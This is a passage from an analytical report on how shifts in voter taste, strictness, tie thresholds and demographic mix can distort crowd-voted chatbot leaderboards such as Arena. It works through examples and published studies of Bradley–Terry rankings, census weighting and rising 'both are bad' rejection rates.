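Severity cancels out because it is the same for A and B, but taste affects the comparison whenever the answers differ in a feature that voters care about. Suppose A is 30 points better in substance, but B's formatting is worth 50 points to voters. B then leads by 20. If the value of the formatting later falls to 25 points, A leads by 5, although neither model has changed.

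Andrich distinguished a judge's taste for a particular object from the judge's general severity, and thought such tastes unlikely to matter among the items of a test. They are much more likely to matter among chatbots, and a good statistical fit does not rule them out. Xing shows that if all voters prefer a certain format or concise answers, Bradley–Terry scores can represent the votes perfectly, because each model's score includes whatever advantage it gains from that preference. This is a distortion if the score is supposed to measure something narrower than what voters like, such as correctness.

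Pooled votes can hide disagreement between voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary electorates ranking six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equal groups each have a different order. Both electorates produce the same 60-to-40 result for every pair, so both lead to the same leaderboard, with a first and f last. In the first electorate, however, 40% of users have their favourite model in last place. If that minority grew to 60%, the leaderboard would reverse even if no user's preferences changed.

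### Ties and rejections bring standards back

The argument about severity applies only to decisive votes. A tie or a "both are bad" vote also depends on the voter's threshold for casting one. Examination boards had a similar problem, which they called the "zero width" problem. Examiners differed in how broadly they understood "same standard", and a wide enough middle category could hide any difference between the boards. Bramley reports that in later comparability studies examiners had to choose one script, and some were advised to toss a coin if they could not decide.

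How a tie threshold affects Arena scores depends on how the analyst treats ties. One method, which Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) associate with Arena in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, counts each tie as half a win for each model. In the votes they studied, about 35% of comparisons between unrelated models were ties. Suppose model A wins 64% of its decisive votes against model B, a lead of 100 points. If 35% of all votes are ties, counting them as half-wins lowers A's share to 59% and its lead to 64 points. If ties rise to 50%, the lead shrinks to 49 points. Under this method, a general rise in ties therefore looks like a fall in discrimination.

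Dropping ties avoids this shrinkage, but it gives more influence to voters who rarely call a tie and to questions that rarely produce one. Dropping "both are bad" votes likewise gives more influence to voters who rarely cast them and to questions that rarely draw them. A voter's severity matters again here, because a "both are bad" vote depends on whether the better answer meets the voter's standard as well as on the difference between the two answers.

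Voters who reject both answers can change a ranking if they do so mainly on certain prompts. In a hypothetical comparison of models A and B, half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and A wins 40% of the easy comparisons and 64% of the hard ones. If every vote is decisive, A wins 52% overall and leads by 14 Elo points. If voters become stricter and reject both answers on half the hard prompts, regardless of which answer they prefer, easy prompts supply two thirds of the decisive votes. A's share then falls to 48% and B leads by 14 Elo points, even though no voter has changed their opinion about which answer is better.

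### When drift favours a model because of its date

Drift in discrimination, taste or thresholds does not always make a comparison unfair. If all the models compete over the same period and the site assigns voters to pairs at random, every model faces the same mixture of standards. A growing taste for long answers will change what the scores measure and help models that write at length, but no model will gain an advantage from the date on which it was judged.

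Arena meets one part of this condition because, in the system Haghtalab and colleagues describe, the choice of models does not depend on who is voting. But the models do not all compete over the same period, which can make a difference appear where none exists.

In a hypothetical comparison, models A and B are identical, and a third model, C, is equally good but writes longer answers. Voters compare A with C at a time when their preference for longer answers gives C a 50-point advantage, so C wins 57% of the votes. They compare B with C later, when length no longer affects their votes, and the two models split the votes evenly. An analyst who pools all the votes and sets C's score to 1,000 gets a score of 950 for A and 1,000 for B.

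| Model | When it met C | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Length worth 50 points | 950 |
| B | Length worth nothing | 1,000 |
| C | Both periods | 1,000 |

B ranks 50 points above A, an identical model. The scores fit the votes perfectly, so no check of fit would reveal the problem, and more votes would only make the false gap look more certain. If A and B had each been compared with C equally often in both periods, they would have tied at about 25 points behind C.

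Direct comparisons between A and B reduce the error but do not remove it. If that pair gets as many votes as each of the others, and its votes split evenly, the pooled fit still puts B about 17 points ahead. The extra votes do reveal the conflict, because A ties with B and B ties with C, but C beats A.

Changes in discrimination can have the same effect. Suppose A and B are identical and both 100 points better than C. If A is compared with C while voters judge carefully, and B is compared with C after discrimination has halved, A will appear to be 50 points better than B. A change in severity between the two periods would not affect the decisive votes, so it would not change the scores.

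### Does one score per model fit Arena's votes?

Giving each model a single score implies that leads add up, so A's lead over C should equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Xing tested this on 57,477 Arena votes between 64 models. Excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The test measures how much of the variation in the results breaks this rule, either because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or because the sizes of the leads don't add up. These inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where each model had a single score. Chance alone would produce an excess this large less than 1% of the time. Xing attributes the idea behind the test to limited attention, but notes that pooling different prompts and voters can create the same inconsistencies.

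Bakshi and colleagues ran a larger test, on 1.8 million votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They started from an old objection to Luce's choice axiom, the rule that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. The objection is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so people may choose between them more decisively than their general popularity suggests. They sorted pairs of models by family relationship before looking at the votes, then estimated how steeply the odds rose with the gap in score for each kind of pair.

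| Relationship between the models | Decisiveness compared with unrelated models |
|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 times |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 times |
| Other models from the same laboratory | 1.12 times |

Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same tendency, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. This conflicts with the simplest form of Xing's explanation, in which pairs that are hard to tell apart should produce less decisive votes.

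Drift could have caused the pattern if siblings met each other in different weeks than they met their other opponents. Bakshi and colleagues therefore gave every model a separate score for each week. The multipliers changed only slightly, to 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other showed no comparable effect, with a multiplier of 0.99.

The misfit has little effect on the leaderboard's order. In the larger dataset, correcting for family relationships moved models by 2.2 points on average, and none by more than 8, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The misfit matters more when a laboratory uses the scores to judge whether its new version beats the old one.

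Differences in voters' tastes could produce the whole pattern. Suppose model A is 100 points better than both a sibling with the same house style and a rival with a different one. A wins 64% of votes against the sibling, since their styles match. Against the rival, A's style adds 200 points to its lead among half the voters and subtracts 200 among the other half. A wins 85% of votes in the first group and 36% in the second, an average of 60%, which looks like a lead of only 74 points. A's lead over the sibling therefore looks 1.36 times as large as its lead over the rival, almost exactly the multiplier for versions of one model, even though every voter follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

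But identical voters could also produce this pattern if each of them found similar answers easier to compare. Varied prompts could produce it too, if sibling models tend to do well and badly on the same questions. Bakshi and colleagues found some support for the prompt explanation in an experiment with four AI judges. The judges tended to divide votes between near-copies when offered three answers, as the theory predicts, but the effect was much weaker when the analysis compared choices within the same prompt, and clear for only two of the judges. The Arena data can't show which explanation is right for human voters, because each prompt there normally receives only one person's vote. Separating these causes would require several people to judge the same pair of answers, and the same people to judge many pairs.

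## When the mix of voters changes

A change in the mix of voters can move a model's score because the score is an average over whoever voted. Suppose one group of voters prefers model A to model B 70% of the time, and another group prefers A 40% of the time. If each group casts half the votes, A wins 55% of them and leads by 35 rating points. If the first group's share falls to 20%, A wins 46% and trails by 28 points, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

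| First group's share of votes | A's share of wins | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 100 |
| 50% | 55% | 35 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 46% | −28 |

The change in A's win rate equals the difference between the two groups' win rates for A multiplied by the share of the vote that moves from one group to the other. Here the groups differ by 30 percentage points and 30% of the vote moves, so A loses 9 percentage points. Near an even result, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points. If two groups differed by only 10 percentage points, moving a tenth of the vote between them could erase a 7-point rating lead, the gap between first and second place in November 2026. The mix can change even if neither group gains or loses members, because one group may start voting more often.

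This happens only if the groups prefer different models. Newcomers may be stricter than earlier arrivals, but strictness alone gives them no reason to prefer B to A. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that newcomers were stricter on Arena.

### Preferences by age, ethnicity and politics

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) measured how much real groups differ. The project, HUMAINE, collected votes on 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that is paid to recruit study participants and so benefits if evaluators conclude that they need representative samples.

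The researchers recruited from 22 groups, or strata. These were three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Participants earned £9 an hour. Each chose a topic and exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models, which received identical messages. An AI system warned people who typed single words or pasted the same text repeatedly. Less than 1.6% of the sample was removed for getting three warnings. Participants then chose a winner or called a tie on five questions: task performance, communication style, fluidity, trust and safety, and overall preference.

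The dataset contains 119,890 judgements, five per comparison, which makes about 24,000 comparisons, or little more than one per participant. Although people could take part again in later rounds, they made so few comparisons each that the data show how groups differ but not whether individuals change.

A participant belongs to an age band, an ethnic group and a political group at once, and any of these could explain a vote. Petrova and colleagues separated them with a hierarchical version of the Bradley–Terry model:

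advantage of A over B = (quality of A − quality of B) + (group adjustments for A − group adjustments for B)

The statistical model gives each AI model one quality score for all voters and a separate adjustment for each demographic group, which represents that group's taste. It adds the adjustments for a voter's age, ethnicity and politics, then scales down the total so that three traits do not count for more than one would. It treats a tie as a third possible outcome. It also pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the votes clearly support a difference. This technique, called partial pooling, stops a few odd votes in a small group from producing a large adjustment.

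Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Participants' preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and ranked first among them in both countries. Older participants also declared ties more often (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group).

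Some ranks would be expected to shift by chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But chance should affect the ethnic and political groups too, and the samples were of similar size, so it is unlikely to explain why age had about twice the effect of ethnicity or politics. The cause of the age difference is unclear. Participants chose their own topics, so older people may have preferred different models because they asked different questions. Whether the cause is taste or topic, the effect on a leaderboard would be the same, because older voters would bring both their tastes and their questions.

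### Weighting votes to the census

If analysts know which group each vote came from, they can keep a change in the mix of voters from changing the score. They estimate each group's preferences separately, then average the estimates, weighting each group by its fixed share of the population instead of its share of the sample. This method is called post-stratification. Petrova and colleagues applied it using US and UK census figures.

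Suppose a model gains 40 rating points among people under 35, nothing among those aged 35 to 54, and loses 40 among those aged 55 and over. These groups' census shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Age mix of the voters (young, middle, older) | Adjustment without weighting | Adjustment with census weights |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | +20 | −4 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | −4 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | −4 | −4 |

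Weighting is less reliable when a group has few voters. In the first row, older people cast 10% of the votes but make up 40% of the population, so each of their votes counts four times, and so does any error in it. HUMAINE avoided most of this problem by recruiting similar numbers for each stratum, which an open website can't do because it doesn't control who votes.

Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, either. HUMAINE's weights do not cover gender, education or occupation. If older programmers replaced older nurses, the ranking might change even though the age shares stayed the same. The method also assumes that age has the same effect whatever a person's politics or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using ties. Effects specific to a combination of two traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates, depending on the country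 and the traits. The largest share was for politics and ethnicity in the UK, but one combination there had only 26 observations, so part of that share may be noise.

Census shares are also only one possible set of weights. A company choosing a coding assistant might prefer to weight votes to match the make-up of its own staff.

### Disagreement among Arena's voters

Arena's 2025 release doesn't include voters' ages or occupations, so researchers have grouped its votes by the language of the prompt. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would disagree about which of two models was better. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the groups disagreed 42% to 47% of the time. For example, Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was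 much more popular on prompts in other languages. These five pairs are the extremes of a long list, so typical disagreement is lower.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reached a broader conclusion from about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models. It ranked the models separately by language, language family, type of task and combinations of these. Across language families, the top five models ranked an average of 5 to 14 places away from their overall positions. Grok-4, third overall, came last on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa.

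These figures probably exaggerate the differences because some groups were small. Moondra and colleagues ranked models for any group with at least 50 votes, but linking 52 models takes at least 51 comparisons. In Italian creative writing, voters preferred Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental Amazon model. None of these voters had compared a model from the first pair with one from the second, yet the method ranked all four. The researchers also judged each ranking by how well it predicted the same votes they had used to fit it, which makes rankings from small groups look more accurate than they are. Still, language groups disagreed more than randomly formed groups, so language probably has some real effect.

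Two other arguments by Moondra and colleagues are weaker. They found that 72% of decisive votes are canceled by someone else's opposite vote on the same pair. But when one model beats another by 64 votes to 36, 72 of those 100 votes cancel, and even identical voters would split this way over a 100-point lead. The researchers also calculated that a 50-point gap between the first and fiftieth models gives the leader only a 53% chance of winning, but on Arena's scale a 50-point gap corresponds to 57%.

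Researchers have proposed a small set of rankings instead of one leaderboard, and found five that together cover over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covers 21%. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five predicts it with enough confidence. This test is easy to pass because two exactly opposite rankings with wide gaps between models would cover every vote, whoever cast it.

Language is also an imperfect proxy for voters' tastes. A model that writes poor Arabic will lose on Arabic prompts even if Arabic speakers want the same things from an answer as everyone else. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, examines taste more directly by estimating how features of an answer affected votes from 2024 and 2025. It reports significant differences in taste between users, mainly over style, including length, tone, formatting and ease of reading.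 A change in who votes could therefore look like a change in the public's taste in style.

### Leaderboards that allow for minorities

Some researchers would replace the single ranking with a method that accounts for disagreement. One candidate is the maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability instead of a rank. A model drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least half the time against any fixed rival.

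Khalaf and colleagues show that this method can be very sensitive to the mix of voters. In their example, 80% of English speakers' votes favor model 1 over model 2, model 1 over model 3, and model 2 over model 3. Spanish speakers' votes split the same way, except that 80% favor model 3 over model 1. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes on each pair, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 and gets a probability of 100%. If they cast 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the probabilities become 49.5% each for models 1 and 3 and 1% for model 2. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, a Bradley–Terry ranking would put model 1 first in both cases.

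Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery. The analyst sets a limit on how much of the vote might move between groups, and a computer finds the probabilities that perform best under the least favourable mix within that limit. With Arena votes split into four language groups, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the limit allowed any mix of the four groups, the robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. As the limit rose, the worst-served groups did better and the best-served ones slightly worse. The method protects only against shifts between groups that the analyst can identify.

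Haghtalab and colleagues keep a ranking but add a condition they call local stability. For every k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer any given lower-ranked model to all of the top k. In their example of a 60-to-40 split, 40% of users prefer the last model, f, to all of the top three. This exceeds the limit of one third, so the ranking fails. The same ranking would pass if the minority were 30%, so the mix of voters still matters under this rule.

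The researchers could not run their method on recorded votes because it chooses each voter's next pair based on earlier answers, so they simulated a crowd. They gave each simulated voter a ranking of 20 leading models that resembled Arena's results for one of 20 kinds of prompt. When voters stayed close to these rankings, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed the test. With moderate variation only the top five failed, and with wide variation every list passed. The failures therefore depend on how similar the researchers assumed the voters in each cluster to be. On Arena, the method would need more comparisons from each person as the protected list grows, but the average user in January 2024 had cast 2.7 votes.

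### How few votes can change the order

A change in the mix of voters affects the ranking more when models are nearly tied. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores to check whether the leader changed.

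In an older public sample of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes moved the lead from one version of GPT-4 to another released about two months earlier. In both votes, the earlier version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have extra influence in the Bradley–Terry model, where removing a loss that had only a 5% chance of happening raises a model's score nearly twice as much as removing a loss to an equal opponent. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

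| Comparisons | Results removed to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena, questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena, models with web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was the most stable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its 80 prepared questions and expert judges, but it also compared only six models.

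These are worst cases, because an algorithm searched for the most damaging votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Rankings based on basketball results also proved fragile, although votes don't decide games. The Arena result shows that two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied. It doesn't show that the whole ranking was arbitrary, but even a slight difference between the voters in two different months could have decided which version came first.

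Careless voters affect a ranking differently. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some votes in a similar Arena sample with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed at 21st. With 1% random votes, only Mistral 7B moved, by two places.

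Random votes favour no model, so they mostly act like a fall in discrimination. If a tenth of votes are random, a model that would have won 64% of the time wins 62.6%, and its lead shrinks from 100 points to about 90. The five-place moves went in both directions and affected models in the crowded middle of the table that had relatively few votes, which suggests they were due to chance. Votes cast with a shared purpose do more damage. Zhao and colleagues tested three models, giving a tenth of the votes to each in turn, and each rose by at least four places.

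Zhao and colleagues knew of no study of how the average user of such a site behaves, so they could not estimate what share of Arena's votes is careless. Careless votes are also hard to recognise, because committed voters can disagree too. When four committed computer science students compared answers to open-ended questions on points such as reasoning and writing style, their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing people's overall rankings of models instead, since these tend to agree more than single verdicts, but this requires many votes from each person.

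### Missing evidence about how the crowd has changed

HUMAINE and the language studies show that groups differ, but they do not show that the groups' shares on Arena have changed. Searches of published work found no measurement of how Arena's voters have changed in age, country, occupation or expertise, though one may exist. Without such a measurement, nobody can calculate how much a change in the mix of voters has moved any model's score.

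The closest evidence on changes in the mix of voters is a single count of users on a related site. *Search Arena* (2025) used IP addresses to locate 11,650 users of Arena's service for models with web search. They came from 136 countries, led by the United States with 18.7%, Russia with 9.9%, Germany with 5.9% and China with 5.5%. The count covers only one specialised service, and showing a trend would require a second count at another date. LMArena has described the community on its main site as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, without giving the share of each.

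Arena's growth makes it plausible that its mix of voters has changed. Only about 90,000 people had voted on the site by January 2024, so most of its millions of visitors today must be new. But if newer voters resemble earlier ones in their preferences and questions, even a hundredfold increase in voters could leave the scores unchanged.

LMArena may be able to settle part of the question. Its *Privacy Policy* lists city, country and age among the personal data it covers, though not every voter may supply them. The company could also infer an approximate country for most votes from internet addresses. A yearly table of votes by country, with each country's preferences between a few unchanged models, would show how the mix of voters shifted and how that affected scores.

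Outsiders can use the public log that Chen and colleagues used as a partial substitute. It covers about 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and labels each with a scrambled code derived from the voter's internet address. The code does not show age, country or occupation, and people who share a connection may share a code. But researchers can use it to follow many voters from month to month and check whether their verdicts on the same models change.

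## When the same voters become harder to satisfy

Suppose voters reject both answers in 17% of comparisons between two models one month, and in 25% six months later. Stricter people may have replaced lenient ones (a composition change), or the same people may have become stricter (a within-rater change). Weighting votes by group can help with a composition change but not with a within-rater change.

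Chen and colleagues looked for both kinds of change in the public log of Arena votes. They focused on "both are bad" votes, or rejections, because these depend most directly on a voter's standards. LMArena told visitors they might sometimes find that both responses "aren't up to your standards", and let each voter decide what those standards were.

### A higher threshold or closer scrutiny

Chen and colleagues assume that a voter forms an impression of each answer's quality and compares it with a threshold, the lowest quality the voter will accept. If neither answer reaches the threshold, the voter rejects both. Otherwise, the voter picks the better one.

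Suppose a voter thinks two answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10, and accepts only answers that score above a threshold of 5.5. The first answer passes and wins. This voter could come to reject both answers in two ways. The threshold could rise to 6.5, perhaps because other chatbots now give better answers. Or the threshold could stay at 5.5 while the voter starts to check facts, finds a mistake in the first answer and lowers its mark to 5. The log records the same vote in both cases, and Chen and colleagues call the voter "pickier" in both.

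A higher threshold and closer scrutiny can affect a ranking differently. A higher threshold increases a voter's severity without changing which answer they prefer. Closer scrutiny can change the preference if it exposes more mistakes in one model's answers than in the other's. Chen and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by showing voters answers that contain known flaws. Voters who had only raised their threshold would notice no more of these flaws than before.

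### Comparing each pair of models with itself

The overall share of rejections is a poor measure of voters' standards because the models kept improving. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose from 823 to 1,067 points. A model drawn from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

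To hold the models constant, Chen and colleagues used only frozen models: 33 dated versions that companies offer as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 models with fixed, public weights. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to different models at different times. This gave them 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024.

They then fitted a regression of this form:

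chance of a rejection = usual level for this pair + β × months since 1 May 2023

The regression gives each pair of models its own baseline rejection rate, which accounts for how good the two models are. The coefficient β is the average monthly change within pairs. If rejections rise in one month from 10% to 12% for a strong pair and from 30% to 32% for a weak one, β is 2 percentage points. If the two pairs also received equal shares of the votes in the first month, but the strong pair received 90% in the second, the overall share of rejections would fall from 20% to 14%, even though β would still be 2 percentage points.

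In the Arena data, β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. Rejections averaged 17.1% of votes. For January to August 2024, β was 1.91 points a month. The interval allows for events that affect all votes in the same week, such as news about AI. Ignoring them would have made the main estimate look more than twice as precise.

These rates should not be extrapolated far. At 1.71 points a month, the rise over fifteen months would be about 26 points, but when Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately, August 2024 was only 17.8 points above May 2023. The monthly rate is higher partly because 92% of the votes came from 2024, when rejections rose faster. Few pairs lasted the whole period, and half the votes were on pairs that met for about two months or less, so the long-run trend comes from many short, overlapping comparisons. Among the few pairs that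 met over at least six months, mostly involving open models from 2023, the rate was 1.10 points a month.

A simpler check gives a similar result without a regression. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. Rejections rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. Some pairs matched models that were among the best available in 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, and others included small open models.

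### Prompts, serving and the voting page

Rejections of a frozen pair could become more common without any change in the voters. People might ask harder questions, companies might run the same model with different settings, or a new page design might make the fourth button easier to find. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation by repeating the regression, either on votes that explanation should affect less or with adjustments for it.

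| Votes or adjustment | Rise in rejections, percentage points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, type of prompt and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Both models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Dated versions with stable answer length | 0.97 |
| Only changes between major updates to the page | 2.61 |
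| Only changes between any updates to the page | 1.03 |

They adjusted for each prompt's language, whether it contained code or mathematics, and seven tags for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. LMSYS had used one AI model to tag every prompt by the same written criteria, so the meaning of the tags did not change as the voters did. Rejections also rose in each of the seven most common languages, by 1.52 to 3.75 points a month.

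However, the log contains no text, and the tags describe questions only crudely. Two requests for code can have identical tags even though one is far harder. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the variation in votes unrecorded features would have to explain to account for the trend. The recorded features explained only 2% of the variation within pairs. If unrecorded features were as strongly linked to the trend as the recorded ones, the two together would need to explain about 23% to remove it. If together they explained 10%, a rise of 0.98 points a month would remain. Unrecorded difficulty could plausibly account for part of the rise, but it would need a very strong influence on votes to account for all of it.

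Comparing votes on the same prompt would be a stronger test. The closest substitute in the log was a set of 115,020 votes on prompts flagged as recurring often. The estimated rise in this set was 1.61 points a month, close to the main result but too uncertain to rule out no rise. Without the prompt text, the researchers also couldn't check whether the mix of recurring prompts had stayed the same.

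"Serving" refers to how a company runs a model, including hidden instructions, randomness settings, and limits on answer length. A company can change these without changing the model's version. Such changes often affect how much a model writes, so Chen and colleagues measured the trend in answer length for 40 models. Only eight passed their strict test of stability. For example, Claude 3 Opus's answers became about 3% shorter each month, and Llama 3 70B's became about 6% longer. Rejections still rose among pairs of stable models, but by about a third less than in the full data. These pairs also cover different models and periods than the full data, so it isn't clear whether serving changes caused part of the overall rise.

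To check whether changes to the voting page explained the rise in rejections, the researchers used the public history of its source code, which records 56 updates, including eleven major ones that affected at least 50 lines. Rejections kept rising between updates. At the major updates, the rejection rate moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points, the same as at 36 comparison dates, and the only two clear changes were decreases. However, the recorded dates are when programmers saved their changes, and visitors may have seen the new page later.

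Chen and colleagues reported 28 versions of the regression. Every version showed a rise, and the rise was statistically significant in all but the one for recurring prompts. The direction of the trend is therefore well supported, but its size is less certain, since the estimates range from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month.

### Returning voters and newcomers

To follow individual voters, Chen and colleagues used the log's scrambled address codes, 24,508 of which appeared over at least a month. These were 6% of the codes in the study but accounted for 29% of its votes. After controlling for differences between codes and between pairs of models, the researchers found that rejections rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. A stricter comparison, limited to 11,642 votes from codes that had voted on the same pair more than a month apart, showed a rise of 2.30 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.0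 to 3.6.

They also examined the first recorded vote from each code. For each month later that a newcomer arrived, their first vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair. Each explanation for the overall rise predicts a different result for these two groups.

| Cause of the rise | Returning voters | Newcomers' first votes |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter people join the site | No change | Stricter each month |
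| People learn from voting on Arena | Stricter over time | No change |
| People get used to better AI everywhere | Stricter over time | Stricter each month |
| Measured change, percentage points a month | +1.90 | +1.25 |

The third explanation fits both measurements on its own, but so would a combination of the first two. Chen and colleagues tested for learning on the site by adjusting for the number of earlier votes from each code. This reduced the rise among returning voters from 1.90 to 1.50 points, so time spent on Arena seems to explain only part of it. The stricter newcomers are harder to interpret, because they may have used better AI before they arrived or may be different kinds of people from those who came earlier.

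Shared codes could mimic this rise, because if everyone at a university has the same code, a change in which students vote looks like a change in a single voter. Large shared networks would tend to be among the most active codes, and dropping the most active 1% only reduced the rise from 1.90 to 1.83 points, which suggests that these networks explain little of it. Households and small offices could still cause the same problem. The opposite error occurs when a regular voter's address changes. The log then treats that person as a newcomer, so some of the "first votes" must come from experienced voters.

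Despite these doubts, the evidence from Arena is better for within-rater change than for composition change. The log's only evidence about composition is newcomers' first votes, which may reflect their experience rather than who they are. If within-rater change is real, keeping the same voters would not have kept their standards constant.

### Adaptation as a possible cause

Chen and colleagues explain the rise with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. According to the theory, people judge things against a reference level formed by all their past experience of similar things. Someone who moves from a noisy street to a quiet one will eventually notice sounds that once seemed faint. In the same way, people who use better and better chatbots would become less satisfied with an old one, even if its answers stayed the same.

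According to the theory, the reference level depends on long experience, so a single encounter should hardly move it. Chen and colleagues checked this with 916,214 votes from people who had already voted at least once. The site, not the voter, had chosen the models in the previous battle. Seeing a strong model in that battle did not make voters more likely to reject the next pair. When the researchers compared votes by the same person, the rejection rate was 0.25 percentage points lower after a model rated 100 points higher.

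This result rules out a quick contrast effect, but any other slow influence could also explain it. The log does not record which AI systems people used elsewhere, so nobody can check whether those who had used better ones became stricter. The average rating of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months, such as public attention to chatbots' mistakes.

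The evidence from the arrival of new leading models is inconclusive. Rejections of frozen pairs rose by 5.0 points around the arrival of one version of GPT-4o in May 2024, but fell by 1.3 points around the arrival of a new GPT-4 Turbo a month earlier. The largest jump, 8.7 points, came on 7 August 2024, when another new model arrived and traffic rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 battles a day. A change this abrupt looks more like a different crowd or a technical change than slow adaptation. Without that final week, the overall rise is 1.56 points a month instead of 1.71.

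Chen and colleagues propose testing the theory directly by giving people stronger or weaker AI for matched tasks, then asking them all to rate the same saved answers. To test it for the period since August 2024, researchers would need newer votes on frozen models. If the theory is right, voters' standards should have risen quickly when models improved quickly and levelled off when progress slowed.

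### Did voters' preferences change too?

If voters become stricter but nothing else changes, they should still prefer the same answer when they pick a winner, because the stricter standard applies equally to both answers. Chen and colleagues tested this by calculating how often the stronger model won when voters picked a winner. They defined the stronger model as the one with the higher Bradley–Terry rating over the whole period, and used only pairs whose ratings differed by at least 20 points.

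In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, and this share stayed flat (0.00 points a month). Over the same period, the rejection rate for frozen pairs rose by about 14 points. Almost all of the added rejections replaced decisive votes, and the share of ties hardly changed.

The estimate still doesn't rule out shifts large enough to matter on a close leaderboard. Its 95% interval includes changes of up to 1.9 percentage points in either direction in the stronger model's share during 2024. For a pair at the average share of 66.5%, a change of 1.9 points would move the stronger model's 119-point rating lead by about 15 points, twice the gap between the top two models in November 2026.

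The first months were also less stable. Within pairs, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level before partly recovering, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below. For a pair at 66.5% in 2024, a share 5 percentage points higher in May 2023 would have meant a rating lead of 160 points instead of 119. The early fall could mean that voters distinguished less sharply between models as Arena's audience widened beyond its first users, but there were few votes in those months, and they covered a small set of early models. The flat trend therefore describes 2024 better than the whole period.

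An average can also stay flat while individual pairs move in opposite directions. If the stronger model's share rises from 60% to 65% in one pair and falls from 65% to 60% in another, the average is unchanged, but the first lead grows from 70 to 108 rating points and the second shrinks by the same amount. In the study, the stronger models' average advantage was steady in 2024, but individual models could still have changed rank.

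### How strictness can shrink a lead

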